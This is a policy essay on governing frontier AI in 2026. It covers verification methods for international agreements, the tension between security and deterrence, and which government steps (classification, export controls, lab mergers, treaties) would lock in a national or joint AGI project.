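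Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, compare serial numbers with the register and put seals on equipment. They can also read power meters, since chips use more electricity under heavy load. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest precedent, because of its detailed technical rules and sophisticated checks. Under START, American and Soviet inspectors could permanently monitor the gates of certain missile factories, and the two countries had to exchange recorded data from missile test flights.

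AI is harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector can identify a missile by its size, but chips that run a chatbot during an inspection can train a forbidden model a few hours later. Inspectors would therefore need permanent instruments or reliable logs as well as occasional visits.

Research leaves even less evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is keeping to a ban, including whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. Protections for dissent would help a national project hear about danger, and could therefore also help verify an international agreement. Whistleblowers will become less useful if AI agents take over most research, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing.

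### Checks that reveal no secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep inspectors away from their methods, and this already causes difficulties for evaluators they have invited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, and a foreign government would be less willing to do that.

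A scheme that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 could check a developer's account of its training without showing the inspectors the model. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights. It gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy but doesn't reveal the weights.
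2. After training, the inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
3. In a sealed computer that both sides trust, the developer loads the weights from the start of each interval and the data it says it used.
4. The computer checks the fingerprints, repeats that part of the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.
5. It tells the inspectors only whether the two match.

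Suppose a training run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 1 percent of them. If the inspectors repeat 300 intervals chosen at random, the chance that they miss every false one is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. They would catch the developer 95 percent of the time and use only 3 percent as much computing power as the original run. But if the developer had lied about only one interval, the inspectors would have a 3 percent chance of finding it.

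The scheme has other weaknesses. Chips don't always produce the same result twice, so the computer must allow small differences, which a cheat could try to exploit. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model interacts with other programs. And the check covers only the training a developer declares, so it works only alongside good chip records.

A zero-knowledge proof would go further, and could remove the need for a shared computer. It is a mathematical proof that a computer followed certain rules, and it reveals nothing else about the calculation. However, producing the proof takes far more computing than the calculation itself. Researchers have used these proofs for small models, but no developer has announced one for a whole frontier training run.

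| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who owns new chips | Could start now, with gaps for older and smuggled chips |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software exists, but a state might fake the answers |
| On-chip limits and licences | What a chip may do | Probably years from resisting a capable state |
| Inspections | Whether a declared site matches its records | Familiar from arms control, but AI has no agreed procedures |
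| Repeating parts of training | Whether a developer's account is true | Suitable for trials, unproven on frontier models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The same, with almost no access | Too slow for frontier training |

Many enforcement and verification measures have been proposed, but fewer have been tried. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the measures in eight proposed agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred. Two friendly governments could test chip records, inspections and repeated training on a medium-sized model now, and let their experts try to cheat. This would cost little and would not commit either government to a joint project.

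### Questions that recur in MIRI's agenda

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* contains about 400 research questions, which Barnett and Scher sort by scenario. Its cooperative scenario is the worldwide halt. Several subjects appear in both that scenario and the one for a US national project:

- **Security.** A halt needs protection for weights and for the ideas behind them. The national project has to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, which takes much the same protection.
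- **Measurement.** The national project needs to know how large the American lead is. Governments enforcing a halt need to know how much computing power a frontier model takes, so that they can decide which chips to monitor.
- **Knowing when to stop.** The agenda asks how a national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. For a halt, it asks what emergency plans AI projects and governments should have.
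- **Cooperation.** Even the national scenario includes questions about reducing races between countries, bringing in foreign projects and changing to a safer strategy.

Other questions matter in only one scenario, such as how a national project would turn AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, or how a halt would use chip controls to maintain a long moratorium. Undecided governments have little reason to start with these. The overlap between the scenarios supports five of the six steps in the table. It provides less support for staff vetting, which matters in both scenarios mainly as part of security.

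### Security could make a solo project easier

Security may be less neutral than the table suggests. If the United States can protect its AI models from everyone, it keeps a longer lead and needs partners less. Much of the work on the highest security levels is also American, so allies could support the research by supplying equipment and later find they had helped build a project that excluded them.

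The objection is right that security changes how much each side needs the other. But weak security wouldn't produce a joint project, because the country with the best spies would steal the model, and potential partners would be reluctant to put money or secrets into a project that leaked.

The United States could keep both options open by sharing its security standard with close allies and helping them build at least one site that meets it. It could also choose equipment that foreign experts can examine, and train some inspectors from allied countries. If it paid for a company's security, it could require the company to accept outside evaluators and the agreed conditions for pausing. These steps would leave a president free to choose a national project and would make a joint one much quicker to set up.

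With these conditions, weight security still fits both models, though it slightly favours a national project because most of the chips are in the United States. A purely American programme at the highest security level fits both less clearly, unless allies have a share in it.

### Hardened sites and deterrence by sabotage

Strong security also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which works only if rivals can see what a project is doing and interfere with it.

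But protection against theft is separate from protection against sabotage. Encryption and limits on outgoing data stop a spy from taking the weights, but not a rival from cutting the power. A government could therefore focus on preventing theft, while building above ground at declared locations and leaving its power supply visible. It would still need enough guards and spare equipment to withstand terrorists.

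Visibility is harder to preserve, because good defences against theft also keep out spies who only want to look. Before the strictest defences are ready, the government could start giving rivals some of the information those spies would have gathered. It could publish its capability scores, tell rivals in advance about very large training runs and offer inspections if the rivals offered them too.

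Ordinary improvements in weight security easily pass the test. Deterrence by sabotage may not work anyway, and leaving weights unprotected would help rivals race as well as monitor the project. But if the government built a hidden or underground site that could survive an attack, rivals would conclude that it planned to continue whatever they did, and they might attack before the site was finished. Such a site fails the test unless the government has first agreed with its rivals on how they can check what happens there.

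### Building sites that inspectors can use later

A data centre built only for secrecy could be very hard to inspect. If its owner mixed military and commercial work in the same halls, foreign inspectors couldn't enter without seeing military secrets. If data left through dozens of connections, inspectors would need instruments on every one. And if the owner had kept no reliable logs, nobody could check earlier training runs. Adding the missing equipment might require shutting the site down for months, and the government would be least willing to do that in the middle of a race.

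Much of the solution is cheap if the builders plan for it. They could:

- put classified military work in a separate building
- send outgoing data through one or two monitored points
- leave room for power meters, cameras and seals that inspectors supply
- give each chip a serial number that someone can read without taking the server apart
- store fingerprints of training records from the first day

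Several of these features also improve security, because a site with few exits and complete logs is easier to defend against thieves. Inspections conflict with security mainly because the inspectors might be spies and their instruments might contain hidden transmitters. Both sides could examine the designs, build several copies of each instrument and choose at random which to install and which to take apart. The inspectors could then rely on the instruments' readings and enter the protected rooms only when something looked wrong.

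A site with these features fits both models, because a joint project could use the inspectors' room and a national project could leave it empty. A secure site without them doesn't fit both, because even if its owner admitted inspectors years later, they would have no trustworthy record of the models its staff had already trained.

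## Which steps would lock in one model, and could they be undone?

Governments can reverse some steps towards a national or joint project within hours, but others could take years to reverse, and a few are permanent. While nobody knows which model will be adopted, a government should be most careful with steps that suit only one model and would be hard to reverse.

### How steps become hard to reverse

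Sharing knowledge is the hardest step to undo. A government that keeps a method secret can still publish it later, but it can't make people forget a method they have learned. Under the U.S. Code, officials can return some information about nuclear weapon design to the restricted category after removing it. That changes who may see the documents from then on, but people who have already read them still know what they learned.

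Laws last because blocking a repeal is easier than passing one. In Congress, opponents of a repeal need to win in only one chamber. After banning the sharing of atomic information in 1946, the United States took 12 years to resume full cooperation even with Britain, its closest ally.

Agencies and contractors often outlast the emergency that created them. The Manhattan Project ran for less than five years, but Los Alamos still designs nuclear weapons 80 years later. Secrecy also involves many people. The legal scholar Hathaway (2021) reports that 4.2 million Americans held security clearances in 2019, almost 1.4 million of them at the top-secret level. Together they produced tens of millions of newly classified documents. Officials can lose their careers for releasing something harmful, but will probably face no consequences for keeping a harmless document secret.

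Rivals' reactions can also outlast the step that caused them. According to a Japanese trade-security briefing, CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), China announced five countermeasures on 5 August 2026, including penalties against seven US companies. It was responding to American restrictions on foreign equipment and on imports from 43 Chinese companies. Governments do lift such measures, but often only temporarily. China's commerce ministry suspended part of an earlier restriction on exports to the United States until 27 November 2026 (MOFCOM, *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定*, 2025).

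### The "born secret" doctrine

Classifying AI research could do more than almost any other step to lock in a national project, and American atomic law offers a model for it. Information normally becomes secret because an official decides that it should. Under the "born secret" doctrine, anything that meets the legal definition of restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it and wherever they work. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The government classified his work, as Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI “Born Secret”?*

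The doctrine grew out of wartime practice. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all atomic information in the Manhattan Project was born classified, and officials gave little thought to the principles for releasing it until the war was nearly over. Quist adds that Congress then carried the project's rigid controls into the 1946 Act. These controls also apply to private research. In 2001 the US government used them to classify a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

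The best-known attempt to enforce the doctrine against a publisher came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on interviews and public information, but the government argued that the danger came from combining them. A judge blocked publication. Within about six months, other people had published similar material and the government had dropped the case, leaving the magazine free to run the article. No higher court ruled on whether the doctrine was constitutional.

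### Whether the doctrine could reach AI

The doctrine probably already covers AI in one narrow case. If a model's output explains how to build a nuclear weapon, that output may be restricted data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. Zhang and Henderson think the weights of an open model could also be born secret if users could retrieve such information from them. For a closed model with filters that work, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. The attorney general can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law, so the government could in theory try to block the release of an open-weight model.

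The Act doesn't cover AI research in general, because its definition concerns nuclear weapons, the materials for them and nuclear energy. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that American officials told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as earlier governments had classified whole areas of physics. The officials would have needed a new law to apply the born-secret doctrine to that mathematics.

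Such a law would face a serious constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the atomic law a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. But they expect courts to treat a ban on publishing research as a "classic prior restraint", which is unconstitutional unless the government can show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A warning that a training method might contribute to a dangerous model several years from now could easily fail that test.

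Mark and Scher think the law would treat algorithms and weights differently. People write and discuss algorithms, so the right to free speech probably protects them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein won a similar argument over Snuffle, an encryption program he couldn't publish without an export licence, although his case set no binding precedent. Weights are instructions to a machine and probably have less protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and would build free-speech protections into any system for licensing them.

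A government could avoid most of these problems by hiring the researchers as contractors, because it can already classify information that contractors produce for it. If OpenAI or Google did its frontier research under a national contract, officials could make that research secret without a new law. They can also issue secrecy orders on private patent applications whose disclosure might harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,321 of these orders in force in about 2013.

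Officials could end this secrecy, but they might neglect to. Most American secrets become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption. Restricted data has no such deadline, so an AI law copied from atomic law would keep research secret until someone decided to release it. Even after a repeal, scientists who had left the field might not return, and allies might have built their own projects after years without access to the main results. A ban on foreign staff would be hard to undo for the same reasons.

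### The June export controls on Anthropic

A government can also restrict finished models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). The department worried that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could acquire the models. Anthropic responded by switching off access worldwide.

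The department had revoked the order by 6 July, according to the Shenzhen trade bulletin *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026). The controls therefore lasted less than four weeks, but they may have changed how other companies behave. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

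The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* presents this sequence as proof that the review is voluntary in name only. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and openly distrusts the president. Still, the sequence is better evidence of licensing in practice than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because it directly concerns who may use a new model and when.

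Foreign governments also learned that Washington could cut off their access overnight. An ally deciding whether to give up its own frontier AI for a share in an American-led project would remember this, even though the order is no longer in force.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It is part of a wider revision that would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others. The banned technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

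The draft has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, which makes the draft milder than the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using the models it covered at all. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licences. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

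It isn't clear that China was responding to the United States. Officials described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). They also have their own reasons for controls, such as preventing the spread of AI that can write malicious software. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Chinese leaders wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. But in July, only weeks after the American order, Reuters reported that they were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models.

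Chinese and American controls on AI can now reinforce each other. The trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might retaliate against China's proposed controls, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). In July, the research firm Trivium China described Beijing as restricting the spread of Chinese open models abroad while Washington restricted their entry into the United States. If this continues, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to contribute its methods to a joint safety project, and an American laboratory might need one to show its model to Chinese inspectors.

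Both governments could still grant exemptions. China's consultation closed on 15 November, and until China publishes final rules, exporters only have to register certain transfers. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They could use the dialogue to agree on exemptions for verification research before either country's rules become harder to change.

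### Military ties

Three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. It directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, which should make them less dependent on any one company. It also calls for contracts that prevent a supplier from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval. For companies that volunteer, it calls on agencies to help vet staff and secure data centres.

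Fudan University's analysis points out that it can be hard to stop using a supplier. The NSA kept using an earlier version of Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic, and the memorandum allows waivers when an agency still needs a company it would otherwise have to drop. The analysis also predicts that other major countries will adjust their policies as the American military adopts AI faster. It comes from a Chinese university, so it may stress the faults of American policy, but these two points don't depend on its account of American motives.

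Buying from several companies is easier to reverse than making one company the army's only supplier. With an exclusive supplier, officers would train on one system, engineers would connect it to classified networks, and the company would have a strong interest in keeping foreign partners out. A joint project could still sell finished models to its members' armies, but the members would first have to agree on how those armies could use them.

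### Merging laboratories

A government could quickly merge the leading laboratories by moving their staff and chips into one project, but separating them again would be much harder. The US government sued to break up the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the split took more than nine years, until 1984. Breaking up an AGI project would also carry a risk that the AT&T split did not, because staff could leave with secrets that could start an arms race.

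Merged laboratories would also share their training methods. If the government later split the project into three companies, each could start with their combined knowledge. That might restore competition, but the new companies would be closer rivals than before and might race harder. Each company could get its old weights back, but the project's best model would have no obvious owner.

A less permanent arrangement would pool computing power for particular training runs and leave the companies separate. Each company could bring its own engineers, keep unrelated research to itself and agree beforehand on who would own the resulting model. The companies would duplicate some work, but they could still check each other's claims, and the government could end the arrangement by returning the chips.

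### The American measures of 2026

The American measures score differently on the four-part test. They tend to favour a national project over a joint one, but most are easy to reverse.

| Measure | Which model it helps | How to undo it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of new models under Order 14409 | National more than joint, since the NSA decides which models count | A new order | A secret benchmark that allies can't check |
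| June export controls | National | Commerce revoked them within four weeks | Foreign doubts about American access |
| NSPM-11 | National | A new memorandum | Reliance on certain models in secret networks |
| September accord | Both, if the controls are sound | Companies can stop complying | New audit teams and habits |
| Super Intelligence Force | Neither yet | The president can dissolve it | Very little |
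| Genesis Mission | Both, for scientific computing | A new order or an end to funding | Computers, data and trained staff |

Several temporary measures could gradually create a permanent system. This is a greater danger than any single law in the table, none of which makes a national project inevitable. For example, if the NSA reviews every important model for five years, companies will organise their releases around its reviews, and Congress may find it easier to write that arrangement into law than to design a better one.

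Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). A mandatory review could also suit a joint project if the law let a civilian body share the results with partners and take over some of the testing. A law that gave the whole review to an intelligence agency would be harder to adapt.

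The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, fits both national and joint projects better. It would require companies to be able to shut down their AI models, and would let the homeland security secretary fine a company up to $20 million a day for not complying with an emergency order. The United States could later give partners a say in when to issue such orders.

### Steps that favour a joint project

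Joint projects have their own forms of lock-in, and shared knowledge is the most permanent. A partner that receives usable weights can delete them in front of inspectors, but nobody can prove that it hasn't kept a copy. Publishing weights is worse, because the copies could be anywhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are published and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because running a large model requires them.

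Training methods are easier to hide than weights, but they become outdated. If algorithms keep improving at the rate described earlier, a country that left the project and learned nothing more would need eight times the project's computing power to match it after two years. A stolen or shared model doesn't become less dangerous in the same way. If it can help someone make a biological weapon today, it will still be able to do so in ten years, unless defences improve.

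Threshold custody is much easier to reverse than handing over weights. If a founding country leaves, the project can encrypt its next model with a new key and give that country no share. The country would keep its share of the old key, but it couldn't use it without help from five others.

Data centres abroad tie a project to the host countries, but the tie weakens as the chips age. A project can stop sending new chips to a site, and the old ones will probably be out of date within about five years. The buildings and power connections will remain useful to the host for much longer. A government that wants to limit its exposure could start with a small, well-secured site abroad and expand it only after inspections have worked for a year or two.

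Countries could easily leave a treaty banning training outside the project, but the ban's effects would be hard to reverse. American companies would have moved their best people and chips into the project. If the ban ended, they would need time to rebuild, while every former member could use what it had learned inside. Loose exit terms are also dangerous, as North Korea shows. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

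Forethought's draft treaty has no rule about leaving. It should specify how much notice a departing member must give, what happens to the chips on its territory, and whether the limit on training still applies to it. A departing country might ignore these rules, but the others would then know at once that it had broken the treaty, and could stop its supply of chips.

Shutdown controls held by other states are different because they are meant to be hard for one state to undo. If the United States could remove them whenever it liked, they would protect nobody. The members should be able to change them together, for example if a lock proved faulty, but not separately. More generally, a step that one country can't reverse alone may be a safeguard, as shared shutdown controls can be. A step that all the members together can't reverse, such as publishing the weights, is a much greater risk.

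### Opening a national project later

In principle, it is easier to turn a national project into a joint one than the reverse. A government that has kept its weights and methods secret can share them later, but it can't take them back once its partners have them. This is the best argument for starting with a national project when nobody is sure whether a national or joint one is better.

A country that has built AGI alone may no longer want to share it. Britain lost its place in the atomic programme once the Americans needed it less, and a country with AGI might need its allies even less. Its officials would be used to deciding alone, its site might be unsuitable for inspectors, and its staff might all hold clearances that foreigners can't obtain. Partners would also find it hard to trust a system they hadn't helped to build, because they couldn't rule out a secret loyalty to the host country.

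The United States could, by contrast, leave a joint project quickly, particularly if half the data centres were on its territory. But the other members would keep their knowledge, their chips and perhaps a working copy of the model, and would have good reason to compete. A failed partnership could therefore produce more rivals than there would have been without it.

An invented example shows how the two problems compare. Suppose the better model is worth 10 points to the world and the worse one 2, so that getting stuck with the wrong one costs 8. Opening a national project to partners costs 3 points, if its leaders agree to do it. Turning a joint project into a national one costs 6, because the partners keep what they have learned. Let *p* be the chance that the joint model is better, and *w* the chance that the leaders of a national project would really open it if so. The expected losses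 are:

- starting national: *p* × [3*w* + 8(1 − *w*)]
- starting joint: (1 − *p*) × 6

The table shows when starting with a national project gives the smaller loss.

| Chance that leaders would open it (*w*) | Start national if the chance that joint is better (*p*) is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 20% | 46% |
| 0% | 43% |

Starting with a national project makes sense if its leaders are certain to open it to partners later, even when the joint model is somewhat more likely to be better. Most of the advantage of starting nationally disappears if they probably won't open it. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show why a promise to admit partners later is worth little unless something makes the leaders keep it. A law that set a date for admitting partners, and let them place inspectors on site before then, would make the promise more believable.

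### An interim treaty

Forethought's plan would avoid locking in major decisions where possible, so MacAskill's draft treaty is only an interim arrangement. Its members would have to replace it with a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Five years is a long time if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, because the United States might no longer need its partners by then. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep them by refusing to negotiate. If the treaty ended, the limits on outside training would end too, and a race could begin at an especially dangerous time.

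A better deadline would come before AGI, for example when AI first does half the research at a leading laboratory. The treaty could also set default terms, to apply if the talks failed, that no member liked much but all could live with. The limits on training would continue, and the American share of the vote would fall to 40 percent, the cap in Intelsat's permanent agreement. This would give the United States a reason to negotiate in good time, but the terms couldn't be too harsh, because it could still leave.

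A fixed date also gives members a chance to leave. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada required them to review it in July 2026. The United States had formally announced its withdrawal by 6 July, according to a headline in the bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心. An interim AGI treaty would be safer if members had to settle a few protections, such as inspections, permanently at the start and left only decisions about votes and money for later.

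### Sunset clauses and declassification dates

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters have to argue for the law again, but they may win. Part of the 2001 Patriot Act that the NSA later used to collect phone records was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept extending it, and it lapsed in March 2020.

Useful laws can also expire by accident. In September 2026 Faegre Drinker warned that legal protections for companies that share information about security flaws would end on 30 September unless Congress acted. These protections supported the voluntary clearinghouse in Order 14409. Sunset clauses are therefore best suited to emergency powers, nationality rules and controls on research. Protections for whistleblowers and inspectors should have no expiry date, because opponents could otherwise end them just by blocking a renewal vote.

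AI secrets need to be declassified sooner than atomic secrets, because an AI method that mattered greatly two years ago may now be common knowledge. Hathaway proposes automatic declassification for government secrets in general. For AI, an agency could review most secret research after two or three years and publish it unless someone gave a specific reason not to. Model weights that could help people make weapons would need longer protection, as would methods that a terrorist group could use with few chips.

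### Staged sharing

Partners can limit permanent mistakes by sharing the least dangerous things first. A national project could start by sharing test results and safety research, then let foreign experts query the model, then admit some of them to the site. It could share training methods later and consider releasing weights last. At each stage, the partners would have to meet agreed conditions, such as passing a security inspection.

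Every country will want the others to go first. A reader of Forethought's note asked what AGI planners should learn from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before controls began. Neither would accept the other's sequence, and the plan failed.

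Small exchanges reduce this problem. If one country lets inspectors into a data centre in return for access to another's chip records, neither loses much if the other cheats. The partners shouldn't make large and permanent transfers, such as handing over usable weights, until they have completed many smaller exchanges. Even then, the leading country might prefer threshold custody.

### The case for committing early

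Keeping both options open takes extra work and can cause delays. Engineers have to leave room for inspectors who may never come, and lawyers have to write rules for two kinds of project. Governments might also delay large investments in power and chips because they don't know who will own them. In the example above, if each model is equally likely to be better and national leaders have a 50 percent chance of opening their project, starting with a national project loses 2.75 points on average and starting with a joint one loses 3. Waiting until the answer is clear is therefore worth at most 2.75 points. If the delay loses more than that, a government should choose and accept the risk of being wrong.

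Flexibility also makes promises less credible, so a government sometimes has to give up the power to change its mind in order to persuade others. An ally will hesitate to close its own frontier programme if the United States can leave the project at any time, and China will doubt an American pause that a president can cancel alone.

Another reason to act early is that countries can more easily accept fair rules before AGI exists, when they don't yet know whom the rules will restrain. If they wait until the facts are clear, the strongest country may no longer need an agreement.

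These arguments support early commitments about conduct more than early transfers of knowledge. The United States could accept inspections, fund a shared verification trial and pass a law that requires Congress to vote before the government merges the laboratories. It could also promise partners a role by a fixed date and put chips on their territory as a guarantee. If the plan failed, the United States would have lost money and some freedom of action, but it wouldn't have given anyone a model they could keep.
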